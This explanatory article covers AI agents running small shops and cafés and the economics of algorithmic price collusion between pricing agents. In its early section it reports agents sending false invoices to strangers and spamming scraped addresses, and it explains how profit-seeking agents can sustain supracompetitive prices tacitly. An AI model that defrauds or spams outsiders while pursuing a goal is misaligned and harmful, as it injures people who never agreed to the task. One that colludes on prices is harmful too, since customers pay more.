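# What many small profit-seeking AI businesses do to the markets they share

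## What is an AI-run small business, and what is it told to maximise?

An AI-run business is one in which an AI agent sets the prices and decides what to stock and buy, with little or no human approval of individual decisions. An agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps, using software tools such as email, a web browser or a bank account. One of the earliest AI-run businesses was a shop in the San Francisco office of Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. By the spring of 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents by letting them run real businesses, had put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of the shop, which consisted of a small refrigerator, a few baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. They named the experiment Project Vend and the agent Claudius.

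Claudius searched the web for products, ordered them from wholesalers by email, talked to customers on the office chat system and changed prices at the checkout. It did not know that Andon Labs was playing the wholesaler. It lost money. According to Anthropic, when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes, a fad among the staff, for less than it had paid for them. It raised a price because of high demand only once, when it increased the price of a citrus fruit from $2.50 to $2.95. It also offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all of its customers, as one of them pointed out.

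Under the instructions that Willison reproduced in *Project Vend*, Claudius was to "generate profits" by stocking the machine with popular products, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The instructions also called Claudius the owner of the machine, but the owner is strictly the person or firm for whom the agent runs the business and who keeps all the profit.

A margin objective is an instruction to maximise the business's own profit or bank balance, with no weight on effects on others. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulation in which an agent runs one vending machine for a year, has a very pure one. The agent must "maximize profits and your bank account balance over the course of one year", and Andon Labs judges it on the final balance alone. When the company leased a real shop in San Francisco for another agent, it again asked for a profit, according to the summary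 in daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports a slightly softer brief for the agent in charge of the company's Stockholm café, which was told to run a profitable café, be friendly and easygoing, and work out the details itself.

Such an instruction can leave out important things, such as how the agent should treat outsiders. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a harsher version of the same test, in which seven models each got $300, an unlocked computer, 72 hours and the directive to make as much money as possible. None earned anything. One sent strangers invoices for more than $12,000 of work it had not done, and another collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from an internet forum and spammed them. The Stockholm agent caused outsiders less trouble,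 though it often sent suppliers several emails with the subject "EMERGENCY" when it made a mistake in an order. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, objected that the suppliers had never agreed to take part in an experiment, and argued that a human should check outgoing actions that affect other people.

An agent told to maximise profit does not necessarily do so. By August 2025 Andon Labs had seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies. Their sales totalled more than $14,000, but no agent had made a meaningful profit. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) attributes much of this to the models' training as helpful assistants, which led them to please customers at the business's expense. One agent sold $50,000 of store credit for $1,000 and then let the customer pay the $1,000 out of the credit. Agents like this are no threat to their customers, but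 reminding the agents of the profit goal helped, and later models have kept to it much better. It is therefore reasonable to ask what happens when agents pursue profit competently.

An instruction also has a horizon, which is how far ahead the agent counts profit when it makes a decision. In *Vending-Bench 2* the horizon is a year. In an earlier Bottleneck Labs test, *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, the agent had 24 hours and was told to grow the business as much as possible, "now". The length of the horizon can change which price is most profitable.

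### What exists at the end of 2026

Small, simple shops have done best. For the second phase of the office experiment, Anthropic and Andon Labs moved Claudius to newer models, let it see what it had paid for each item, and added machines in New York and London. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that loss-making weeks had largely disappeared by December 2025. One of the most helpful changes was requiring Claudius to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before quoting them. This tended to raise prices, and it made waits longer. Anthropic still withheld the means of payment so that a human would see each purchase first, which makes Claudius a borderline case under the definition above. Andon Labs' co-founder, Lukas Petersson, has since said he doubts humans could run the vending machine much better, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run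 vending machine* (2026). He has an interest in the claim, but the simulated results point the same way. On *Vending-Bench 2*, the best model, GPT-6 Astra, turned $500 into an average of about $15,500 over the year.

Businesses with rent and wages have done worse. Andon Market, the San Francisco shop, opened in April 2026 under Luna, an agent that runs on Claude. Luna chose the products, commissioned a mural, and hired two people to do the physical work. It began with $100,000 and had $60,000 left by September, according to an SFGate reporter quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The reporter found no other customers inside on a sunny weekday afternoon, and complained that humans had to rubber-stamp Luna's decisions. That was true of at least one large decision. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that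 when Luna recommended dismissing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, people at Andon Labs reviewed the case and carried out the dismissal.

The Stockholm café also opened in April, under an agent called Mona that runs on Google's Gemini. In its first weeks it took in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000 of a $21,000 budget, including set-up costs, 3,000 rubber gloves and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Sales had not picked up by November, when the café made fewer than ten on most days. Tuutti (2026) found in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that on many of those days the bill for running the model matched or exceeded the takings. According to *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of the company's account, Andon Labs blames high rents and the cost of human staff for the losses at both sites and expects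 both to become profitable.

Other firms want to run many such businesses. Light Anchor, a two-person start-up, owns one main consumer brand and several experimental online stores, with separate agents for strategy, merchandising, marketing and engineering. According to *Light Anchor*, its profile on the website of its investor Y Combinator, the company aims to run thousands of consumer businesses with little or no human intervention, all sharing one platform and one record of past decisions. In September 2026, Andon Labs opened a waiting list for Pion, the software behind its own shops, so that other people could hand their businesses to an agent. Light Anchor owns all its brands, so it could lawfully set their prices together, but Pion's businesses would have many owners, even where the same model made the decisions for all of them.

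The most recent test used Pion. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, or MMM-Bench, three leading models each thought up five businesses and tried to make the most profit from real customers, but all fifteen businesses lost money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business started on November 30 with $1,000 of capital, a bank account, a website and email, and had 77 hours to trade. Andon Labs did set some limits on conduct, including a ban on unsolicited outreach and a requirement to make refunds easy.

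| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

These losses leave out the cost of running the models, so the true losses were larger. Astra won without selling anything, because it had concluded that doing nothing was most profitable. *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, relays Andon Labs' view that this conclusion owed more to pessimism than to data. Still, the conclusion makes some sense over a 77-hour horizon, because a new business pays for advertising before it has a reputation or returning customers, and an agent that counts only three days of profit has little reason to make that investment.

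The AI-run businesses in MMM-Bench competed mainly for places on a leaderboard. One sold same-day funeral programmes and another sold energy-code reports to builders, so neither had any reason to watch the other's prices. Nobody has yet observed a dense local market of AI-run shops, where several agents with different owners sell similar things to the same customers. Evidence about such a market has to come from economic theory, from simulations (including contests between simulated vending machines), from data on the older pricing software that petrol stations and online sellers use, and from automated trading in finance.

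### Why a local market has few sellers

Someone who wants a cold drink chooses among the two or three kiosks within a short walk, even if the city has a thousand. If those thousand kiosks stood on 400 street corners, the average corner would have two and a half. Prices depend much more on the number of kiosks on the corner than on the number in the city.

Fixed costs keep the number of kiosks on a corner low. A kiosk pays rent and needs a machine, a permit and deliveries whether it sells ten drinks or a hundred. Each newcomer takes part of a limited local demand, and at some point the share left for one more kiosk no longer covers its fixed costs. AI management could make room for more kiosks by removing a manager's salary, but the rent would remain, so it is hard to say how many more. Online, customers aren't limited to sellers within walking distance, but specialisation can also keep the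 number of sellers low. A family that needs printed funeral programmes by this afternoon, for example, may find only a handful.

Each seller's price visibly affects its rivals' sales when there are only one or two of them, but has almost no effect on any one rival when there are hundreds. With so few rivals, an agent can also check all their prices at any time.

### Two kiosks and two prices

Take two kiosks on the same corner, each with its own owner and its own agent. Each drink costs the kiosk 1 to buy. Every day each kiosk sells

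10 − 2 × (its own price) + 1 × (the rival's price)

drinks, on average, so half a drink is no cause for alarm. If one kiosk raises its price by 1, it sells two drinks fewer. One of those two customers goes to the rival and the other buys nothing.

The competitive price is the price at which neither kiosk can earn more this period by changing its own price alone. Economists call it the one-period Nash price. To find it, call the kiosk's own price p and the rival's price r, and suppose the agent considers raising p by one cent. It gains a cent on each of the 10 − 2p + r drinks it sells. It also loses two hundredths of a drink, and each lost drink would have brought in p − 1. At the best price the gain and the loss cancel out:

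10 − 2p + r = 2 × (p − 1), which gives p = 3 + r/4.

This is the kiosk's best reply to any price the rival might charge. The rival follows the same rule, so the two prices settle where each is the best reply to the other. With equal prices, p = 3 + p/4, so p = 4. Each kiosk then sells 6 drinks a day and earns 3 on each, for a daily profit of 18. Neither gains by changing its price alone, since a kiosk that charged 5 or 3 while its rival stayed at 4 would earn 16.

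The monopoly price is the price that would maximise the two kiosks' combined profit, which is also what a single owner of both would charge. Now both prices rise by a cent together. Each kiosk again gains a cent on every drink, and with equal prices it sells 10 − p of them. But it loses only one hundredth of a drink, because the customers who would have crossed over to the rival have no cheaper kiosk to go to. The balance becomes

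10 − p = p − 1, which gives p = 5.5.

Each kiosk sells 4.5 drinks, earns 4.5 on each, and makes 20.25 a day. The whole gap between the prices of 4 and 5.5 comes from that customer who crosses over, because her switch is a loss to a kiosk acting alone but not to a joint owner.

Any price above 4 is supracompetitive. Even the competitive price of 4 is four times what a drink costs the kiosk, because two sellers whose products are not quite interchangeable keep a healthy margin when they compete hard. Prices can also fall below the competitive level. If both kiosks charged 2, each would sell 8 drinks and earn 8 a day, which might not cover the rent.

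Both kiosks would benefit if they both charged 5.5, but each could then earn more by cutting its own price. If the rival charges 5.5, the best-reply rule gives a price of 3 + 5.5/4, or 4.375.

| Prices | Drinks sold per day | Profit per day |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 4 | 6 each | 18 each |
| Both charge 5.5 | 4.5 each | 20.25 each |
| One charges 4.375, the other 5.5 | 6.75 and 3.375 | 22.78 and 15.19 |

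The kiosk that cuts its price gains about 2.5 a day, and the one that doesn't loses about 5. If the second kiosk then applies the same rule, it sets its price at about 4.09, the first responds by moving to about 4.02, and within a few rounds both prices are back near 4.

### Agreement, reaction and the length of the horizon

Sellers can hold prices above 4 in two ways. In explicit collusion, they communicate and agree on prices or on who sells what. For example, one kiosk's agent might email the other, propose 5.5, and get a yes. In tacit collusion, they keep prices above the competitive level without communicating, by reacting to each other's prices. For example, one agent posts 5.5 and, whenever the other goes lower, drops to 4 the next morning, until the other finds that undercutting is unprofitable. Customers pay the same for drinks in both cases, but competition law in most countries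 forbids the agreement and generally places far fewer limits on sellers who only watch and respond to each other's prices.

A high price does not prove that either is going on. Two agents might both charge 5.5 because they overestimate demand in the same way or apply the same standard mark-up. In that case neither is reacting to the other, and an agent that tried a lower price would earn more.

Tacit collusion depends on the period over which an agent is told to maximise profit. If both kiosks charge 5.5 and one agent is told to make as much profit as possible today, it cuts its price to 4.375 and earns 22.78 instead of 20.25. If the same agent is told to maximise profit over a year, it has to consider how the rival will respond. If the rival charges 4 from the next day on, the first kiosk earns 18 a day instead of 20.25. The extra 2.53 from the first day is gone by the third, and over the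 remaining 364 days the cut costs the owner 819. The agent is still maximising only its own kiosk's profit, but over a year it may earn more by leaving the price at 5.5.

Economists express this weighting of the future as a discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 for how much profit one period later is worth compared with profit now. An agent that cares only about today has a discount factor of 0. The instruction in *Vending-Bench 2* amounts to a factor of 1 during the year, since a dollar earned in December adds as much to the final balance as a dollar earned in January. Nothing counts after the last day, so on that day the agent has the same incentive as one told only to make money today.

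## Can sellers that look only at their own profit end up with high prices?

If both kiosks' agents know which day of trading is their last, both will cut their prices that day. Neither then has anything to lose by cutting a day earlier, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier day, back to the first. Two agents that follow this reasoning, each certain that the other does too, charge 4 all year. But the reasoning fails without both a known end date and complete confidence in the rival's reasoning, and most shops have no planned last day. Economists therefore usually study sellers who expect to go on trading indefinitely.

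### How much the future has to count

Suppose each kiosk's agent charges 5.5 until either agent charges less, and then charges 4 permanently. For simplicity, suppose also that an agent that undercuts its rival drops its price straight to 4.

| Prices | Profit per day |
|---|---|
| Both charge 5.5 | 20.25 each |
| Both charge 4 | 18 each |
| One charges 4, the other 5.5 | 22.5 and 13.5 |

An agent that holds its price earns 20.25 every day. An agent that undercuts earns 22.5 once and 18 on every later day. With a discount factor δ, a steady income of 1 a day is worth 1 + δ + δ² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − δ). So holding is worth 20.25/(1 − δ), and undercutting is worth 22.5 + 18δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both by (1 − δ) shows that holding pays when

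20.25 ≥ 22.5 × (1 − δ) + 18 × δ, which gives δ ≥ (22.5 − 20.25) / (22.5 − 18) = 0.5.

The numerator is the 2.25 that the seller gains from the cut on the first day. The denominator is that gain plus the 2.25 that the seller loses on each later day. The most profitable cut, to 4.375, earns 22.78 and raises the threshold slightly, to 0.53. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) gives the general form of this ratio, which is the gain from undercutting divided by the difference between the undercutter's profit and the competitive profit.

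A discount factor of 0.5 means a dollar tomorrow is worth fifty cents today, and hardly any owner is that impatient. At an interest rate of 10% a year, the daily discount factor is about 0.9997. Almost any agent that gives real weight to next week's profit is therefore above the 0.5 threshold, though an agent told to count only today's profit is below it.

The punishment doesn't have to last forever. If both kiosks charge 4 for two days and then go back to 5.5, the undercutter gains 2.25 once and loses 2.25 twice, so holding the price at 5.5 is more profitable than undercutting at any discount factor above about 0.62. The threat is believable because 4 is the competitive price, and neither kiosk could earn more by changing its own price while the punishment lasts. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a study for the European Commission, presents both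 points as conditions. Retaliation has to cost the undercutter enough to deter it, and the other sellers have to benefit from carrying it out.

More sellers make this harder. Take n shops that sell exactly the same thing and share the monopoly profit equally. A shop that goes a cent lower takes the whole market for one period, after which the price falls to cost and nobody earns anything. Holding gives each shop 1/n of the profit in every period, and undercutting gives it all of the profit once, so holding pays when

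(1/n) / (1 − δ) ≥ 1, which gives δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

| Sellers | Lowest discount factor at which the high price holds | Same threshold as an interest rate per period |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 5 | 0.8 | 25% |
| 10 | 0.9 | 11% |

A period here is the time it takes rivals to respond. At an interest rate of 10%, the formula gives a limit of 11 shops holding the high price if they revise prices once a year, and more than 3,000 if they revise them daily. The limit therefore does little to prevent high prices among sellers that react quickly, as software does. Other obstacles probably matter more in a crowded market. Ivaldi and colleagues point out that many sellers who cannot talk to each other will struggle to settle on a price to hold, and that high profits attract new shops when it is easy to open one.

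This theory shows which prices could last but not which of them sellers will reach, since two kiosks that charge 4 every day are also doing the best they can against each other. Around 2020, economists began looking for an answer by letting simple learning programs trade against each other in simulated markets.

### Programs that learned to answer price cuts

Most of these studies used Q-learning, a method in which an agent finds out by trial and error what each action is worth. The agent keeps a table with a row for every situation and a column for every price it may charge. Each cell holds an estimate of the total discounted profit from charging that price in that situation and choosing well afterwards. At first the agent picks prices mostly at random. As time passes, it more and more often picks the price with the highest estimate. After each period it corrects only the cell it has just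 used:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this period + δ × best estimate in the new situation).

The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. Suppose α is 0.15 and δ is 0.95, both kiosks charged 5.5 yesterday, and the agent's estimate for cutting to 4 is 400. It cuts and earns 22.5. The rival responds by charging 4 from then on, so the best estimate in the new situation is 360, the value of earning 18 a day indefinitely. The corrected estimate is 0.85 × 400 + 0.15 × (22.5 + 0.95 × 360), or about 394.7. With more tries it falls towards 364.5, well below the 405 from holding at 5.5. This gives the agent a reason to keep its price at 5.5, even though nobody has told it anything about punishment.

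*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) reports the best-known experiment of this kind. Two sellers of slightly different products each chose among 15 prices, and each saw both prices from the period before. Each seller's table therefore had 3,375 cells, one for each of the 15 prices in each of 225 situations. On a scale from 0% for the competitive profit to 100% for the monopoly profit, the pairs ended at 85% on average. At that level, each kiosk would earn about 19.9 a day.

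The team then forced one seller to undercut the other for a single period. The other cut its price in the next period, and in most cases both were back at their old prices after five to seven periods. The seller that undercut lost money by doing so in more than 95% of the runs. When Calvano and colleagues made the sellers give less weight to future profit, by lowering the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.35, the profit gain fell to 16%, roughly as predicted. Up to 12 percentage points of that remaining gain could have come from rounding the competitive price up to the next price on the list. The gain was 64% with three sellers and 56% with four, so extra sellers helped customers but did not restore competition. Letting one seller enter and leave at random brought the gain below 60%.

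In these simulations both sellers set their prices at the same time, whereas Klein (2021), in *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, had them take turns. With few prices to choose from, the Q-learning agents reached collusive prices that neither had a reason to change. With more prices to choose from, they increasingly ended in price cycles, but still above the competitive level. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) describes a Q-learning agent that learned a very simple punishment. It answered a price cut with one period at the competitive price, then raised its price again. An owner who wants such a rule could program it directly.

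### Did the agents really learn to punish?

The newest reexamination also found high prices but casts doubt on the explanation for them. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of agents in the same simulated market. Prices ended two thirds of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, which for the kiosks would be about 5. Again, a forced one-period price cut lost money, this time in 92% of the pairs. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then switched the learning off and tested what each agent would do in situations it had rarely met.

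When they forced one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level, the other cut its price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, just as it did after an undercut. A seller trying to protect a high price would have little reason to respond to a rise with a cut. They also paired the agents with a scripted rival that charged a high price until it was first undercut, then charged the competitive price forever. Within four periods, 77% of the agents had undercut it. When they paired agents from different training runs, the average price fell to 13% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, or about 4.2 for the kiosks.

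Undercutting was profitable if a seller planned it well. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the best possible sequence of prices for each agent while holding its partner's strategy fixed, and found that it would have raised profit by 17.5% on average. Only one pair had both agents already doing as well as they could. They conclude that prices stayed high because the agents had stopped experimenting before they found the better sequences.

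The new tests don't completely settle the matter. They used a single discount factor, 0.95, so they leave open why the high prices in the original experiment faded as the horizon got shorter. Calvano and colleagues had also found that new partners brought the profit gain down to about 20%, but that it mostly recovered when the agents kept learning. The explanation makes no difference to customers, who pay about 5 either way, but it matters a great deal when a better agent enters the market. A real threat of retaliation would deter that agent from undercutting, but if the high price is only a habit, the agent can work out how to undercut and gain the 17.5%.

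### High prices from misreading customers

Sellers can also end up with high prices without reacting to each other. A real agent has to estimate its customers' demand by trying different prices. A kiosk that raises its price by 1 sells two fewer drinks, but only one fewer if the other kiosk happens to do the same that day. When prices rise together like this, an agent that ignores its rival's price will underestimate how much its own price increases reduce its sales.

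The effect on price is easy to work out. Suppose that whenever one kiosk's price goes up by 1, the other's goes up by k on average. The agent then sees 2 − k lost drinks for each increase of 1, and prices settle where

10 − p = (2 − k) × (p − 1), which gives p = (12 − k) / (3 − k).

If the experiments are unrelated, k is 0 and the price is 4. If k is one half, the price is 4.6. If the two prices always move together, k is 1 and the price is 5.5, which is the monopoly price. Each agent might aim only for profit today and estimate that the price it is charging is the most profitable one.

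Hansen, Misra and Pai described this route in 2021, in *Algorithmic Collusion: Supra-competitive Prices via Independent Algorithms*. According to the summary in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024), two copies of an algorithm that makes no random choices will try the same prices at the same time, so neither gets data on what happens when it alone is cheaper.

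*Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) shows that this can also happen to sellers that are not exact copies and whose experiments start out unrelated. Each seller tries prices independently for a while and estimates demand from its own price and sales. It then keeps charging what looks like the best price and updating the estimate. During this second phase, the two sellers' prices begin to move together and their estimates become distorted. Two other recent studies that the paper discusses, by Light and Wang and by Yang and colleagues, suggest a remedy. Sellers that kept making independent random changes to their prices in every period ended at the competitive price, unless something else tied their prices together.

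An agent can make a similar mistake by learning only about the prices it has charged. Say each kiosk's agent chooses between 4 and 5.5 and keeps a running average of what each price has earned. After both agents have charged 4 for a while, the average for 4 has fallen to 18. The average for 5.5 hasn't changed since the agent last charged that price. It is perhaps 19, so the agent goes back to 5.5. The other agent's averages have changed in much the same way, so it goes back to 5.5 at about the same time. Neither average measures what 4 would earn while the rival charges 5.5, which is what the agent needs to know. Banchio and Mantegazza studied learners that become synchronized like this and named the effect "spontaneous coupling". *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024) discusses their work.

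The remedy for high prices is for each agent to estimate what the prices it didn't charge would have earned. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes tested this in 2024 with agents that considered only the current period. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, prices fell to the competitive level once the agents updated their estimates for every price. So agents with a short horizon do compete, provided they also have a sound estimate of what a lower price would earn.

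### Simulated traders that gave up too early

Traders in financial markets face a very similar choice. A trader with private information about an asset's value reveals some of it with every purchase, because the purchase moves the market price. A few such traders earn the most in total if they all trade cautiously, which corresponds to charging 5.5, but each could gain in the short term by trading more aggressively.

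Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market with traders that learned by trial and error. The traders kept their profits above the competitive level for two reasons. One reason was that, where there was little random trading to disturb prices, they learned to trade cautiously until a large price swing set off a period of aggressive trading. This resembles the kiosk that drops its price to 4 when its rival undercuts it.

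The other reason was a fault in the learning, which the researchers call over-pruning. An aggressive trade sometimes loses money through bad luck. A trader that then underrates the trade and stops making it never discovers the mistake, but one that overrates a trade keeps making it and soon corrects the estimate. The traders therefore abandoned aggressive trades that would have been profitable. Dou told Fortune that they "just believed sub-optimal trading behavior as optimal" (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Artificial stupidity’ made AI trading bots spontaneously form cartels when left unsupervised*). Because they all made the same mistake, they all profited from it. A kiosk's agent could go wrong in the same way if it tried a low price on one rainy day and never tried it again.

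*Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (Brown, 2025) objects to calling behaviour "collusion" when it involves no agreement, communication or intent. Tacit collusion requires no agreement, so the objection doesn't apply to the traders that responded to price swings. It is stronger for over-pruning, where no trader needs to respond to any other. A competition authority that searched for messages between sellers would find none in either case.

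### One seller commits to a rule, the other studies it

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that high prices can arise without retaliation or mistakes, which caused all the high prices described so far. In their model, one seller installs a pricing algorithm and leaves it running. The algorithm has a no-regret guarantee, which means that in the long run it earns about as much as the best single fixed price would have earned against the prices the rival actually charged. This is a sensible property to want in pricing software. A second seller then looks for a profitable way to price against the algorithm.

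An algorithm that looks only at its own profit can settle on a high price if its rival often charges one. Suppose two shops sell identical drinks that cost them nothing, and each day one customer buys the cheaper drink if it costs no more than 10. The second shop tosses a coin each morning to decide whether to charge 10 or 4.8. The first shop's algorithm could charge just under 4.8, sell every day, and earn about 4.8 a day. If it charges just under 10, it sells on only half the days but earns about 5 a day on average, so it settles on that price. The customer then pays about 10 on half the days and 4.8 on the other half. That averages about 7.4, while strong competition would have brought the price close to zero.

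The coin flip does not depend on the first shop's prices, so it cannot be a threat. The second shop earns 2.4 a day, and the first earns twice that and has little reason to replace its software. But the arrangement depends on the second shop looking beyond today's profit. If it cared only about today, it would see the first shop's price just under 10 and go slightly lower every morning, and the first shop's algorithm would gradually follow it down.

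Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that the second seller doesn't have to be good at setting prices. Prices stay above some fixed fraction of the monopoly price as long as the second seller earns at least what it would by picking prices at random. The fraction in the proofs is small, but in their numerical results it is about 74% or more. But they also prove that when two shops sell identical goods and both use one of the common no-regret methods, prices end at the competitive level. The risk of high prices is greatest when the sellers are unequal, for instance when one corner kiosk rents standard pricing software and the agent running the other has time to study how that software behaves.

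### Can shops learn this fast, and will their agents be alike?

The pairs in the original Q-learning experiment needed 850,000 periods on average before their behaviour settled. That would take about 2,300 years for a kiosk that changed its price once a day, and eight years for one that changed it every five minutes. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel argue in *Artificial Collusion*, first circulated in 2022, that this is far too slow to matter to any firm. They add that both sellers have to use the same algorithm, settings and list of prices, and start at the same moment, even though the first alternative pricing rule the researchers tried earned more. They think so much coordination would itself suggest a cartel. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes that there is no evidence that firms commonly use Q-learning to set prices.

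The objection about speed is strong but incomplete. In the experiment by Calvano and colleagues, profits began to rise long before behaviour settled, and agents with new partners adjusted in less than a tenth of the original time. A software company could also do most of the training before selling the product. The objection about identical agents looks weaker for AI-run businesses than for the firms of 2022. Many owners may rent an agent from the same supplier, as they could through Andon Labs' Pion, so their shops would share software and settings without any agreement among the owners.

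The results also depend on details of the experiment, such as how many prices the agents can choose from. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso gave their agents 200 prices instead of 15, the average price fell from 64% to 23% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. Calvano and colleagues had found a milder effect, in which 70% of the extra profit remained with 100 prices, but they measured profit rather than price and trained their agents until behaviour was stable.

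Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues ran a broader test in *How language model agents reshape price competition* (October 2026). As a baseline for sellers that run on language models, they first had seven standard learning algorithms, not including Q-learning, compete against each other. Two sellers offered identical goods, and the cheaper one took the whole market. Each algorithm played every other and a copy of itself, which made 28 pairings. Each pairing ran for ten million periods, with ten repetitions.

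Most pairings ended at or very near the competitive price, including 20 of the 21 that did not involve an algorithm called UCB. One of the seven algorithms was PPO, a common method that explicitly maximises profit over a long stretch of time, and five of its seven pairings ended at competitive prices. A long horizon makes tacit collusion possible, but evidently doesn't cause it by itself. The choice of algorithm clearly matters a lot, because identical goods don't fully explain the difference from the earlier experiments. When Calvano and colleagues made their products perfect substitutes, Q-learning pairs still kept more than 77% of the extra profit.

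UCB (upper confidence bound) was the main exception. It estimates the profit from each price, adds a bonus for prices it has rarely tried, and picks the price with the highest total. When two copies of UCB competed, prices stayed 93% of the way from cost to the highest allowed price. Bichler and colleagues do not trace the cause, but the result fits the account by Hansen, Misra and Pai, since UCB chooses by a fixed calculation and two copies can easily end up trying the same prices at the same time. Prices ended lower, at 25%, when UCB faced PPO, and were competitive in its other five pairings.

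The pairings that reached competitive prices took a long time to do so. Some of the algorithms could see the rival's price and calculate what every other price would have earned, much as some of Asker, Fershtman and Pakes's agents could. Others learned only from their own profits.

| Which sellers can calculate what other prices would have earned | Typical time to reach competitive prices | At one price change a minute | At one price change a day |
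|---|---|---|---|
| Both | under 10,000 periods | under a week | under 28 years |
| One | 50,000 periods | 5 weeks | 137 years |
| Neither | 600,000 periods | 14 months | 1,600 years |

The slowest pairings needed several million periods, and a few runs had still not become competitive after ten million, which is 19 years of changing the price every minute. The objection that den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel raised about collusion therefore applies to competition as well. An algorithm that starts with no knowledge and learns only from its own sales will spend years experimenting in a real shop, often at prices well above the competitive level. Prices become competitive far sooner when sellers can see their rival's price, but sellers also need that information to punish a price cut.

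## What has pricing software done to prices in real local markets?

Software companies have long sold finished pricing products, so a shop doesn't have to wait years for an algorithm to learn pricing from scratch. Economists have measured what happened to prices after petrol stations, online sellers and landlords began using these products. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) explains why the effect is hard to measure. Firms rarely announce that they have bought pricing software, and those that buy it differ from those that don't, so a simple comparison of their prices can mislead. Even if the software raises profits, it may do so by identifying which customers will pay more, without affecting competition.

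### Petrol stations in Germany

Germany publishes the prices at its petrol stations, so a station's software can follow every rival in the area. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used these prices in the study that Clark and Ershov summarise under the same main title. They couldn't see which stations used software, so they looked for sudden changes in how many times a day a station changed its price, how fast it responded to rivals, and how strongly it reacted to crude oil prices and to local weather. For each of these four measures, they found the week with the strongest statistical evidence of a change. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of those weeks fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this test, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, when pricing software seems to have become widely available in Germany.

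A station might buy pricing software because its local market is changing, and that change could itself affect the station's margin (the price minus what the station pays for fuel). Assad and colleagues therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted the software. A brand's head office may help its stations pay for new technology, and that decision should have little to do with conditions in any one local market. By this estimate, adoption raised margins by about 15% on average, but the effect depended heavily on neighbouring stations.

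| Local market | Effect of adoption on margins |
|---|---|
| A station with no local rival | No increase |
| Two or three stations, of which only some adopt | No increase |
| Two or three stations, all of which adopt | Almost 40% higher than where none adopt |

Margins rose only at stations with rivals, which suggests that the software weakened competition. If it had only predicted drivers' behaviour better, stations without rivals should have gained too. A 40% higher margin would put the two kiosks' price at 5.2, four fifths of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. Pump prices rose by a much smaller percentage than margins, because tax and the cost of fuel make up most of the pump price.

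Where all the stations had adopted pricing software, a station became more likely to answer a rival's price cut immediately with a cut of its own, but no more likely to follow a price increase. A competitive station would also match cuts, so this behaviour alone is weak evidence of collusion. Combined with higher margins, it looks more like tacit collusion, because a fast response removes almost all the gain from undercutting. A kiosk that gains 2.25 from undercutting its rival for a twelve-hour day gains only about 3 cents if the rival responds within ten minutes.

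The study's main weakness is that nobody observed the software itself. Harrington (2024) writes that a product from one supplier, a2i Systems, was widely adopted in Germany, but Assad and colleagues did not know which stations used it. Two stations may have shared a supplier, and so in effect had one adviser, or they may have used different suppliers' programs that separately learned to keep prices high. Clark and Ershov want competition authorities to carry out a census to find out which programs stations use. Some of the 20% may also have been stations whose managers simply started paying more attention. The brand's decision is a reliable predictor only if head offices weren't also changing something else that affected margins at the same time.

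### Repricers on Amazon

A repricer is software that changes a seller's prices automatically, often based on rivals' prices. Most repricers apply a fixed rule and learn nothing. They are common on Amazon Marketplace, where independent merchants sell through Amazon's website.

Chen, Mislove and Wilson (*An Empirical Analysis of Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon Marketplace*, 2016) collected sellers' prices in two automated sweeps of the site and used them to identify likely users of pricing software. According to Website Magazine's *The Buy Box and Algorithmic Pricing in Focus*, they found that Amazon was much more likely to feature these sellers in its "buy box", which holds the button most shoppers click, even though their prices could be higher. Wilson said 60% of them charged more than the lowest price available for the product.

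This comparison can't show that the software raised anyone's price. Sellers who buy a repricer may also be larger, have better ratings or deliver faster, and so win the buy box at a higher price even without the software. The comparison does suggest that a marketplace affects how hard its sellers compete. A seller has less reason to undercut when the cheapest offer often isn't the one customers see first.

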